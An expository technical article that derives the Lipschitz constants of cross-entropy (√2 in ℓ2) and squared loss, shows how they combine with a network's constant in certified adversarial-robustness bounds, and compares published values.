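# Lipschitz constants of cross-entropy and squared loss in robustness bounds for neural networks

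## The quantities in the bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, moving its input by a distance of 1 moves its output by at most 3. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down a form of this inequality in an 1864 study of Fourier series and later used it to say when a differential equation has only one solution (Brau, Piras et al., *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

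In machine learning, the Lipschitz constant describes how sensitive a neural network is to small changes in its input. Interest in it grew with the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs, typically images, that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that the network misclassifies. The bound uses two Lipschitz constants, one for the network and one for the loss, which scores how wrong a prediction is. The product of these constants and the size of the input change is an upper bound on how much the loss can rise.

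An attack on a network searches for a harmful perturbation of an input. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input. If it fails, then according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, either the network is robust or the search missed a better perturbation. Robustness scores based on attacks are therefore optimistic. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats the share of test images that survive an attack as an upper bound on the true share, because stronger attacks may exist and nobody can search every point near an image. A proved bound covers all of those points, but it can be too large to establish that a robust network is robust.

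### A classifier and its losses

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and picks one of several classes. A simple neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, usually adds constants called biases, and then applies a nonlinear function, called the activation, to every entry. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer skips the activation and outputs one score per class, called a logit. The vector of logits is written z, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

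A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, two hidden values, three classes and no biases:

x = (1, 0.5)  W1 = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]  W2 = [[2, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]]

Multiplying x by W1 gives (1 + 0.5, 1 − 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Multiplying by W2 gives the logits z = (3, 0.5, 0). The true class is the first, so the network predicts correctly. Its margin (the true class's logit minus the largest other logit) is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

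Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes everything sum to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here the exponentials are about 20.09, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 22.73, so the probabilities are about (0.883, 0.073, 0.044). Adding the same number to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes that builds a two-layer ReLU network of the same form, uses this cancellation to keep the exponentials from overflowing. The cancellation matters here because it means that only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

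Cross-entropy is the loss −log p_y, where y is the true class and the logarithm is natural. In the example it is −log 0.883, or about 0.124. For comparison, three equal logits would give log 3, about 1.10. Substituting the softmax formula gives cross-entropy directly in terms of the logits:

−log p_y = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y

In the example, the loss equals log(1 + exp(−2.5) + exp(−3)), where the largest exponential term contains the margin, 2.5. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite gap between the true class's logit and the others.

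Squared loss compares the output with the label entry by entry. The label takes one-hot form, a vector with 1 in the true class's position and 0 elsewhere, here (1, 0, 0). Applied to the logits, squared loss is

½‖z − (1, 0, 0)‖² = ½(2² + 0.5² + 0²) = 2.125

which is large for a correct and fairly confident prediction, because a logit of 3 overshoots its target of 1. Some authors drop the factor ½. Others apply squared loss to the probabilities instead of the logits, and then the same prediction costs only about 0.010. So "the squared loss of this network" is ambiguous until one says what goes into it, and the same will be true of its Lipschitz constant.

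### Measuring a change

To say that a perturbation is small one needs a norm, a rule that assigns a length to a vector. The three norms in common use differ in how they combine the entries. For the vector (3, −4):

- the ℓ1 norm adds the absolute values and gives 3 + 4 = 7;
- the ℓ2 norm, ordinary Euclidean length, gives √(9 + 16) = 5;
- the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute value and gives 4.

The choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on an image lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at the same time, whereas an ℓ1 limit of 0.1 caps the sum of the absolute changes across all pixels at 0.1. In the example, moving the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4) is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, about 0.141 in ℓ2 and 0.2 in ℓ1. The set of all inputs within distance ε of x is called the ball of radius ε around x, and ε is called the perturbation radius.

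A second norm comes in with the gradient, the vector of a function's partial derivatives. For a small step δ, the function changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient g with δ. How large can that dot product get if δ has length at most 1? The answer is the dual norm of g:

‖g‖∗ = the largest value of g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Take g = (3, −4) again. Among steps with ℓ∞ length at most 1, δ = (1, −1) maximizes the dot product with g, giving 7, the ℓ1 norm of g. With ℓ1 length at most 1, the best step puts all its length on the entry of g with the larger magnitude, so δ = (0, −1) and the dot product is 4, the ℓ∞ norm. With ℓ2 length at most 1, the best step points along g, so δ = (0.6, −0.8) and the dot product is 5, the ℓ2 norm. In general, the maximum over ℓp steps of length at most 1 is the ℓq norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are paired and ℓ2 is paired with itself.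 The fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack, moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient, which is the best ℓ∞ step if one treats the loss as linear.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all a and b in its domain.

The norm on the left measures outputs and the norm on the right measures inputs, and the two can differ. Any pair of points gives a lower bound on L. In the example, the step from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4) changes the logits from (3, 0.5, 0) to (2.6, 0.5, 0). This is a change of 0.4 for an input change of 0.141, so the network's constant in ℓ2 is at least 2.83. The cross-entropy rises from 0.124 to about 0.180, a change of 0.056 for a logit change of 0.4, so the loss has a constant of at least 0.14. Testing more pairs can raise these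 lower bounds but cannot prove that they have reached the true constants.

Using the gradient avoids this problem. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, start from a theorem about differentiable Lipschitz functions that output a single number. On an open convex domain, the Lipschitz constant of such a function equals the supremum of its gradient's dual norm. The supremum is the least upper bound, which the norm may approach without reaching.

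The supremum of the gradient's dual norm is large enough to serve as a Lipschitz constant. For any two points a and b, the change in the function from a to b is the integral, along the straight line between them, of the gradient's dot product with b − a. By the definition of the dual norm, that dot product is at most ‖gradient‖∗ times ‖b − a‖, so the total change is at most the gradient's largest dual norm along the line times the distance. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) applies this integral to cross-entropy and obtains √2 in the ℓ2 norm.

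L must be at least ‖gradient‖∗ at every point. For steps from a point in the direction that attains the dual norm there, the ratio of output change to input change approaches ‖gradient‖∗ as the step length shrinks to zero.

The first half uses convexity to keep the straight line inside the domain. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, the two tips can be close together while the only path between them inside the domain is long. A function with a small gradient everywhere could then take very different values at the tips, and its Lipschitz constant would be larger than its gradient norm anywhere in the domain. The set of all logit vectors is convex, and so is a ball around an input.

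ReLU is harder to handle because it has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. Latorre and colleagues exclude it for that reason. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) covers ReLU, and functions with several outputs, by fixing one direction in output space and following the output in that direction along the line from a to b. This gives a Lipschitz function of one variable, which has a derivative almost everywhere. Integrating that derivative recovers the whole change, and the kinks contribute nothing to the integral. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, treat kinks with a generalised gradient, built from the limits of gradients at nearby smooth points. For ReLU at zero, it contains every slope from 0 to 1.

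The other fact the calculation needs is that constants multiply when one function feeds into another. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

‖g(f(a)) − g(f(b))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L_g L_f‖a − b‖

provided that the norm on the output of f is the same as the norm on the input of g. The product is an upper bound and can overshoot. Suppose f doubles only the first coordinate of a vector and g doubles only the second. Each has constant 2 in ℓ2, and the rule gives 4, yet applying both merely doubles the whole vector, and the true constant is 2. The slack arises because the direction that f stretches most is not the direction that g stretches most. A deep network applies many functions in a row and can collect such slack at every layer.

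### The bound and what it needs

The worst-case loss at an input x is the largest loss over all inputs x′ in the ball of radius ε around x, with the label held fixed. Write λ for the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the logits, and Λ for the Lipschitz constant of the map from input to logits, or any proved upper bound on it. Then

worst-case loss ≤ loss at x + λΛε

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) derives this inequality for the average over a data distribution, but the same argument works for each input separately. Changing x by at most ε moves the logits by at most Λε, which changes the loss by at most λΛε. This holds for every x′ in the ball, including the worst one, and averaging over the data gives the published version. The worst-case loss is also never below the loss at x, because x itself is in the ball, so it lies in an interval of width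 λΛε.

The radius ε is measured in input units, Λ in logit change per unit of input change, and λ in loss change per unit of logit change. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 divides ε by 255 and multiplies Λ by 255, which leaves the product unchanged. Taking ε from one scale and Λ from the other makes the bound wrong by a factor of 255.

Errors with norms are harder to notice. The radius ε must be measured in the input norm used to define Λ, and Λ and λ must be defined with the same norm on logits. Cisse and colleagues use a single ℓp norm throughout. Luo and colleagues also define constants that go from ℓp on the input to ℓq on the output, a notation they describe as non-standard in mathematics but useful for proving robustness. Multiplying an ℓ∞ radius by a Λ for ℓ2 inputs is an error. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and if each changes by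 ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 ε, or about 55 times ε, so the resulting bound could be too small by that factor.

The task then has five steps.

1. Find λ for the chosen loss, in a stated norm on the logits.
2. Bound Λ from the network's weights and activation functions. An overestimate makes the result looser but leaves it true. An underestimate ruins it, and Latorre and colleagues warn that lower bounds and heuristic estimates, however informative, certify nothing.
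3. Check that the norms match at the input and at the logits, and convert where they do not.
4. Compute the loss at x with one forward pass, then add λΛε. For the example network under cross-entropy, this means adding to 0.124.
5. Interpret the result. A ceiling on the loss is not yet a statement about which class the network predicts, and a ceiling far above the losses that occur in practice may be true and still useless.

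## The Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy

The first of the five steps is to find λ. The cross-entropy loss, log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y, is differentiable everywhere, so λ equals the supremum of the dual norm of its gradient.

### The gradient in the logits

Take the derivative with respect to one logit, z_j. The derivative of log Σ_k exp(z_k) is exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is the softmax probability p_j. The term −z_y contributes −1 when j is the true class and 0 otherwise. As a vector,

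gradient of the loss = p − e_y

where e_y is the one-hot label. In the example network p is about (0.883, 0.073, 0.044) and the true class is the first, so the gradient is about (−0.117, 0.073, 0.044). Raising the first logit lowers the loss. Raising either of the others increases it, at a rate equal to that class's current probability. The entries sum to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

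The true class's entry has magnitude 1 − p_y. The remaining entries are the probabilities of the wrong classes, which are positive and also add up to 1 − p_y. This is enough to work out the norms:

- The ℓ1 norm adds the two parts and is exactly 2(1 − p_y).
- The ℓ∞ norm is exactly 1 − p_y, because no single wrong class can have a probability above that.
- The ℓ2 norm is at most √2(1 − p_y). For positive numbers, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, so the wrong classes add at most (1 − p_y)² under the square root, next to the (1 − p_y)² of the true class.

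For the example these norms are 0.233, 0.117 and 0.144. The ℓ2 ceiling is 0.165.

For a given p_y, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient is close to its maximum when one wrong class holds nearly all of the wrong probability. If the K − 1 wrong classes share it evenly, the norm is only √(K/(K − 1)) times 1 − p_y, and with 1,000 classes that factor is about 1.0005. The loss is therefore steeper when a network confuses an image with one other class than when it spreads the same wrong probability over many.

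### From the gradient to λ

The ℓ2 argument works for any exponent q and gives a ceiling of 2^(1/q) (1 − p_y), where 1/q counts as 0 for ℓ∞. Since 1 − p_y can come as close to 1 as one likes, the supremum over all logits is

λ = 2^(1/q)

where q is dual to the exponent of the norm on the logits.

| Norm on the logits | Dual norm, on the gradient | λ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 |
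| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 2 |

When a network is confidently wrong, its cross-entropy loss nearly equals the gap between the leading wrong logit and the true class's logit. The Lipschitz constant is the most this gap can widen when the logits change by a vector of norm 1. In ℓ∞, both logits can move by 1 in opposite directions, which widens the gap by 2. In ℓ2, each can move by 1/√2, which widens it by √2. In ℓ1, their movements can total only 1, so the gap widens by at most 1.

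For example, suppose there are three classes, the first is the true one, and the logits are (−t, t, 0). As t grows, the second class's probability approaches 1, and the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the logits approaches √2.

| t | p_y | ℓ2 norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 1.153 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 1.379 |
| 6 | 0.000006 | 1.4125 |

The gradient norm of cross-entropy is strictly less than √2 at all finite logits, because softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 0. The difference in loss between two distinct points is the integral of the slope along the line between them, so it is strictly less than √2 times their distance.

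λ does not depend on the number of classes. Two classes are enough to approach the supremum, and adding more does not increase it, so λ in ℓ2 is √2 for both a classifier with ten image classes and a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A robustness bound can still depend on the number of classes if it converts between norms unnecessarily. If each of K logits changes by at most r, the logit vector changes by up to r√K in ℓ2, and multiplying by √2 bounds the change in loss by r√(2K), or about 44.7r for 1,000 classes. Using the ℓ∞ constant gives a bound of 2r directly.

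If the change in each logit is known, it gives a tighter bound than any of these constants. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so it changes by at most the largest signed logit change minus the smallest. For example, if every logit rises by between 0.9 and 1.1, the loss changes by at most 0.2, whereas the ℓ∞ constant gives a bound of 2.2.

### One score, scaled logits and soft labels

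Many two-class networks output a single score s instead of two logits. With the label coded as c = +1 or c = −1, their loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−cs)). Its derivative with respect to s has magnitude 1 − p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct label, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

This agrees with the constant √2 for two logits, because the score corresponds to z_1 − z_2, and taking that difference has ℓ2 constant √2. The factor is now part of the network's constant instead of the loss's. A bound that combines λ = 1 with a Λ for the two-logit network omits it and can be too small by a factor of √2.

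Some networks multiply their logits by a scale τ before softmax. The gradient of the loss with respect to the unscaled logits is then τ(p − e_y), where p is computed from the scaled logits, and the ℓ2 constant becomes τ√2. Dividing the logits by a temperature t gives √2/t. The scaling can instead be treated as the network's last layer, which multiplies Λ by τ and leaves λ at √2, but including τ in both Λ and λ counts it twice.

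A larger τ raises the global constant but can lower the slope at a particular point. In the example, setting τ = 2 scales the logits to (6, 1, 0) and raises p_y to 0.991. The global constant doubles to 2.83, but the ℓ2 norm of the gradient with respect to the original logits falls from 0.144 to 0.023.

Other factors that multiply the loss also multiply its Lipschitz constant. A class weight of 3 triples the constant for examples of that class. Measuring the loss in bits, with logarithms to base 2, divides the constant by log 2 ≈ 0.693, so a constant of √2 becomes about 2.04.

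With soft labels, the target is a probability vector u instead of a one-hot vector. The loss is −Σ_j u_j log p_j, and its gradient is p − u. Two probability vectors are at most √2 apart in ℓ2, 2 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ∞, so the constants in the table remain valid, though they can be slightly too large for a fixed u. The distance from u to p is convex in p, so over all probability vectors it is largest when p gives one class probability 1.

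Label smoothing, for example, mixes the one-hot label with equal probabilities for all classes. Giving 10% of the weight to the equal probabilities turns the label (1, 0, 0) into u ≈ (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The corner farthest from u is one of the wrong classes, at distance 1.344, so λ in ℓ2 is 1.344. Smoothing also removes the factor 1 − p_y from the gradient norm. As p_y approaches 1, the norm tends to 0.082, the distance between (1, 0, 0) and u, instead of to zero.

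### Means and sums

Software may average or sum the loss over a batch of n examples. The constant depends on this choice and on how one measures a change to the n logit vectors.

For a batch of n examples, the Lipschitz constant depends on how changes in the logits are measured. If all the logit vectors are concatenated and the change is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the gradient of the summed loss consists of n concatenated gradients, each with norm below √2. Its norm is therefore below √(2n), and the gradient of the mean loss has norm below √(2/n). If instead each example's logits can move independently by up to r in the ℓ2 norm, each loss changes by at most √2·r, so the mean changes by at most √2·r and the sum by at most n√2·r.

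| | Constant for the mean (n = 64) | Constant for the sum (n = 64) |
|---|---|---|
| One ℓ2 norm for the whole batch | √(2/n) (0.177) | √(2n) (11.3) |
| A separate ℓ2 limit for each example | √2 (1.414) | n√2 (90.5) |

The two rows are consistent. If every example moves by r, the joined vector moves by √n·r, and multiplying by √(2/n) gives the same bound, √2·r. Robustness tests usually perturb each image separately, so the second row applies, and a mean loss has constant √2 for any batch size.

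The same arithmetic applies to a language model, which outputs one logit vector over its vocabulary at each of T positions. The sum of the T losses is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, while training code commonly reports the mean per token. For 1,000 tokens with a separate limit at each position, the constant is √2 for the mean and about 1,414 for the sum. T counts only the positions included in the loss, so it excludes padding.

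A sequence differs from a batch in how the network computes the logits: changing an early token can change the logits at every later position, whereas changing one image in a batch normally affects only that image's logits. A valid Λ for the sequence must therefore bound either the norm of the logit changes at all these positions together or the largest change at any one of them.

### Probabilities as the input

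The analysis so far treats cross-entropy as a function of the logits. As a function of the probabilities, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The loss is −log p_y, which has slope −1/p_y in p_y and slope zero in the other entries, and 1/p_y grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Raising p_y from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by log 2, about 0.69, or 69 per unit of probability. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowers the loss by the same amount, or about 6,900 per unit.

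A common fix is to assume that p_y never falls below some floor δ. *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a theoretical study of how many training examples a language model needs, noting that software keeps probabilities away from zero for numerical stability. It derives a constant of 1/δ in ℓ2 and a maximum loss of −log δ. The constant is valid and close to the smallest possible value, which is √(1 − 1/K)/δ because probabilities must sum to 1, ruling out some directions of change. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the loss is at most 13.8 but the constant is a million. The leading term of the paper's sample-size requirement for next-token prediction contains the square of the constant, or 10¹². If the network's output were the logits instead, that factor would be 2.

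Bounding the logits also gives a floor δ on p_y. If every logit lies between −B and B, then p_y is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)exp(2B)), where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and B = 5, this makes the Lipschitz constant 1/δ about 198,000. This constant grows with the number of classes and exponentially with B, while the constant with respect to the logits, √2, depends on neither.

Multiplying the constant on probabilities by softmax's own constant, 1/2, gives a poor constant on logits. The product is 1/(2δ), which is 50 for δ = 0.01 and 500,000 for δ = 10⁻⁶. It is too large because it combines the steepest slopes of the two functions, which occur at different points. The gradient of p_y in the logits is p_y(e_y − p), so when p_y is small, softmax is flat in p_y while the logarithm is steep. Multiplying this gradient by the logarithm's slope, −1/p_y, cancels p_y exactly and leaves p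 − e_y.

The product of the softmax and logarithm constants is larger than the direct constant for every floor δ on p_y. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the logits with p_y ≥ δ form a convex set. The direct argument applies within that set and gives √2(1 − δ). Even at δ = 0.5, the direct constant is 0.707 and the product is 1. For a robustness bound, it is best to end the network at its logits and treat softmax and the logarithm together as the loss.

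### The constant of softmax

Softmax's own Lipschitz constant still matters when a loss or a later layer takes probabilities as its input. Many papers have used the value 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) lists nine that do so for the ℓ2 norm and proves that the correct value is 1/2 in every ℓp norm.

Softmax has several outputs, so its derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian. Its Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm, which is the greatest length that the matrix can give to a vector of length 1. Row i of the Jacobian has p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries have magnitudes that sum to p_i(1 − p_i), so the whole row has an absolute sum of

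2p_i(1 − p_i) ≤ 1/2

with equality when p_i = 1/2. The largest absolute row sum is the operator norm for ℓ∞. The largest absolute column sum is the operator norm for ℓ1, and it has the same value because the matrix is symmetric. For the norms in between, Nair uses an interpolation inequality,

‖A‖_p ≤ ‖A‖_1^(1/p) ‖A‖_∞^(1 − 1/p)

and with both factors at most 1/2, the result is at most 1/2 for every p. A logit scale multiplies the Jacobian, so the constant becomes τ/2.

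Nair also proves that no smaller constant holds. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the Jacobian norm equals 1/2 whenever some class has a probability of exactly 1/2, as with the logits (log 2, 0, 0), which give probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). In the norms in between, the Jacobian norm reaches 1/2 with two classes, but with three or more it only approaches 1/2 as two of the probabilities approach 1/2 and the rest approach 0.

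Results in papers that assumed a constant of 1 are therefore valid but looser than necessary. Using a constant that is too small is more serious, because a certificate that relies on it could fail. Nair notes that Xiaojun Xu and colleagues give 1/4 in a 2022 paper on certifiably robust transformers. This is the largest slope of one probability with respect to its own logit, but it is too small for the whole vector.

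The measurements in Nair's paper add less than the proof. Nair applied small random perturbations to logits or attention scores and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. The ratios stayed well below 1/2 for logits of the image classifier ResNet-50 on 25,000 images, while the largest ratio for attention scores from the language model GPT-2 was 0.4999. Random perturbations give only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, and among hundreds of logits they rarely point in the most sensitive direction, so the low ratios for ResNet-50 do not establish that softmax is insensitive on its logits.

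On the example network, the earlier step from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4) moves the logits by 0.4 in ℓ2 norm. The constant 1/2 bounds the resulting change in the probabilities by 0.2, and the actual change is 0.059.

Softmax and cross-entropy are most sensitive at different points. Softmax changes fastest when two classes tie, and there the cross-entropy gradient has a norm of only about 0.707. Cross-entropy is steepest when the network is confidently wrong, where softmax hardly changes.

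### Why published values differ

Cisse and colleagues state upper bounds of √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞ without proof. The derivation above confirms both and shows that neither can be lowered. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* gives the general form 2^(1/p′), where p′ is the dual exponent, called q here. This formula agrees with both bounds. If one source gives √2 and another gives 2, they may only be using different norms.

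A value of 2 for the ℓ2 norm is a different matter. Wu Fung and Berkels (2024), in *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks*, study networks whose output is the solution of an equation rather than the end of a fixed chain of layers. They derive the same gradient, p − e_y, and then apply the triangle inequality:

‖p − e_y‖ ≤ ‖p‖ + ‖e_y‖ ≤ 1 + 1 = 2

The triangle inequality is tight only when the two vectors being subtracted point in opposite directions. Neither p nor e_y has a negative entry, so the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, and by Pythagoras the distance is at most √(1 + 1) = √2. Their result is therefore correct but loose. The constant multiplies the complexity term in their bound on expected loss, so using √2 would shrink that term by 29%. They describe the bounds as not particularly tight, and this factor accounts for only a small part of the looseness.

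The factor 2 also appears in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods that measures how often predictions survive random perturbations. One of its theorems concerns changes to the network's weights instead of its input. If the network's outputs have Lipschitz constant L_θ in the weights, then the worst-case cross-entropy has constant 2L_θ. Taking the worst case over perturbations does not increase the constant, because the maximum of several functions with constant C also has constant at most C. *PRBench* does not specify a norm, but the factor 2 holds in every ℓp norm. For ℓ2, √2 would be enough.

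The largest discrepancy comes from letting the label vary. Bienstock, Muñoz and Pokutta (2018), in *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming*, show that a linear program can train a network to near-optimality. They want to write the program before seeing any data, so they treat inputs, weights and labels as variables and define one Lipschitz constant over all three jointly, in the ℓ∞ norm.

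If the label is treated as a variable, cross-entropy is −Σ_j y_j log p_j, and its slope in the label entry y_j is −log p_j. That slope grows without limit as p_j approaches zero, so no finite constant holds over all logits. In the example, the three label slopes are 0.124, 2.624 and 3.124, so they contribute 5.87 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, while the logits contribute 0.233. Bienstock and colleagues restrict inputs and weights to the range from −1 to 1, which bounds the logits and keeps the constant finite, but the constant then depends on how large the logits can get. Its size matters for their purpose because the constant is raised to a power in the formula for the size of the linear program. Robustness bounds are unaffected because they compare two inputs under the same label.

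### When √2 is pessimistic

On the example, the local ℓ2 gradient norm is 0.144, about a tenth of √2. The ratio is typical of a fairly confident correct prediction. Since p_y = exp(−loss), the ceiling √2(1 − p_y) depends only on the loss:

slope ≤ √2(1 − exp(−loss))

For small losses, this bound is close to √2 times the loss. The gradient norm is at most 0.014 at a loss of 0.01, 0.894 at a loss of 1, and 1.344 at a loss of 3. The global constant is therefore loosest for inputs that the network classifies correctly and confidently, which are the inputs that robustness guarantees mostly concern. It is nearly exact for confident mistakes. If the third class were the true one in the example, the loss would be 3.12 and the gradient norm 1.304.

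The gradient norm can rise as the logits move, so a small value at one point does not justify a small Lipschitz constant for a whole ball. At (3, 0.5, 0), the norm is 0.144. Shifting weight from the first logit to the second raises it to 0.714 at (1.75, 1.75, 0), where the two classes tie, and to 1.282 at (0.5, 3, 0), where the network is confidently wrong. The distance from the first point to the last is 3.54. Over that distance, a bound that used 0.144 throughout would allow the loss to rise by 0.51, while the actual rise is 2.5 and the global constant allows 5.0.

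Further in the same direction, the actual slope approaches √2 and the error of the global bound approaches about 2.62, the sum of the original margin and the original loss. This error is a small fraction of the bound for very large logit changes, but it can be most of the bound for small changes around a confident prediction.

A smaller constant is valid if it holds for every logit vector that the perturbation can produce. For instance, if p_y stays above 0.8 throughout the ball, √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28 can replace √2. Proving this bound on p_y requires a limit on how far the logits can move, which comes from Λ.

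## The Lipschitz constant of squared loss

Squared loss has no global Lipschitz constant in the logits. For a one-hot label y, the loss ‖z − y‖² has gradient 2(z − y), whose ℓ2 norm is twice the distance between the logits and the label. In the example network this distance is ‖(2, 0.5, 0)‖ ≈ 2.06, so the loss is 4.25 (the earlier value of 2.125 included a factor of ½) and the gradient norm is 4.12. With a first logit of 30 instead of 3, the gradient norm would be about 58. Squared loss keeps getting steeper as the logits move away from the label, unlike cross-entropy, whose gradient norm never exceeds √2.

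A theorem that assumes a Lipschitz loss covers squared loss only if the network's outputs are bounded. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) assumes a Lipschitz loss and verifies that cross-entropy (with constant √2), binary cross-entropy (1) and hinge loss (1) qualify with no condition on the outputs.

### Limiting the outputs

Suppose every output satisfies ‖z‖ ≤ B. The difference between two squared losses factorises:

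‖z − y‖² − ‖z′ − y‖² = (z − z′)·(z + z′ − 2y)

A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the second vector here has length at most 2B + 2‖y‖. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2(B + ‖y‖). *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives this proof. No smaller constant holds on the whole ball, because the gradient norm equals 2(B + ‖y‖) at the output of length B that points directly away from y.

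Other forms of the loss rescale the constant. The last column takes a one-hot label, B = 5 and K = 10 outputs.

| Form of the loss | λ in ℓ2 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ‖z − y‖² | 2(B + ‖y‖) | 12 |
| ½‖z − y‖² | B + ‖y‖ | 6 |
| ‖z − y‖²/K | 2(B + ‖y‖)/K | 1.2 |

Software that reports mean-squared error usually computes the last form. Dividing by K reduces λ and the loss by the same factor, so it does not make a network more robust. The rules for averaging over a batch are the same as for cross-entropy.

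One way to bound ‖z‖ by B is to clip each entry to the range from −M to M, which gives B = M√K. Clipping never moves two output vectors further apart in ℓ2, so any valid Λ stays valid. But it can create ties. For example, clipping (3, 2, 0) to the range from −1 to 1 gives (1, 1, 0). Scaling any vector longer than B down to length B avoids this because it preserves the order of the logits.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) uses the same box, [−M, M]^K, and gives the constant 2√K·M. This is the Lipschitz constant of ‖z‖², which is squared loss with the label at the origin. If the label can be anywhere in the box, the largest distance between the prediction and the label doubles, and the constant becomes 4√K·M.

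A bounded activation in the last layer has a similar effect. One of the networks in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) ends in 128 tanh units, and each class has a random target vector. The outputs and target entries all lie between −1 and 1, so the distance between an output and its target is less than 2√128 ≈ 22.6. The Lipschitz constant of squared loss is therefore at most 45.3, or 0.35 if the loss is averaged over the 128 entries.

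Without clipping or a bounded activation, B can come from the network's own constant. If every input has length at most R, then

‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(0)‖ + ΛR

because x is at most R away from the zero input. The example network has no biases, so f(0) = 0, and its Λ is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, the product of the constants of its two weight matrices. For a perturbation radius of 0.1, R must cover the perturbed inputs as well, so R = 1.118 + 0.1 = 1.218. This gives B ≈ 3.45 and λ ≈ 8.89, and the worst-case loss is at most 4.25 + 8.89 × 0.283 ≈ 6.76.

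The result can be far worse for larger inputs. A 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can have an ℓ2 length of 55. If Λ = 10 and f(0) = 0, then B is about 554 and λ is about 1,110. The robustness bound multiplies λ by Λ, and λ already grows with Λ, so the bound grows roughly with the square of Λ.

Bienstock and colleagues bound the outputs using only the ranges of the weights, biases and inputs. If these all lie between −1 and 1, a layer with w inputs multiplies the largest entry by at most w and adds at most 1. After k layers the bound is U = 1 + w + … + w^k, which is about 1.01 million for w = 100 and k = 3. Their ℓ∞ constant for squared loss is 4K(U + 1). Half of it comes from treating the label as a variable, so 2K(U + 1) is enough when the label is fixed.

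### A bound that needs no B

It is easier to bound the distance first and square it afterwards. By the triangle inequality, moving z by r changes its distance from a fixed point by at most r, so ‖z − y‖ has Lipschitz constant 1 everywhere. An input perturbation of size ε moves the logits by at most Λε, and therefore

worst-case squared loss ≤ (‖z − y‖ + Λε)²

For the example at ε = 0.1 this is (2.062 + 0.283)² ≈ 5.50. The true worst case is about 5.47. (Both hidden values stay positive throughout the ball, so the network is linear there and one can maximise the loss directly.)

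Expanding the square gives

loss + 2√loss · Λε + (Λε)²

so the slope at x is 2√loss per unit of logit change, and the last term accounts for the steepening along the way. One could instead take the largest gradient norm that the perturbation can reach, 4.69, and use it as λ. That gives 5.58, slightly more, because it applies the final slope to the whole step. For the halved or averaged loss, one divides the right-hand side by 2 or K. The bound also holds for the mean loss over a batch if the root of the mean loss replaces ‖z − y‖.

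Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use the same dependence on √loss. They train networks with a penalty on γ, the largest gap within the ball between the loss and its linear approximation at x. For the halved squared loss, they prove that the change predicted by the gradient is at most

2√(2 · loss · (γ + e))

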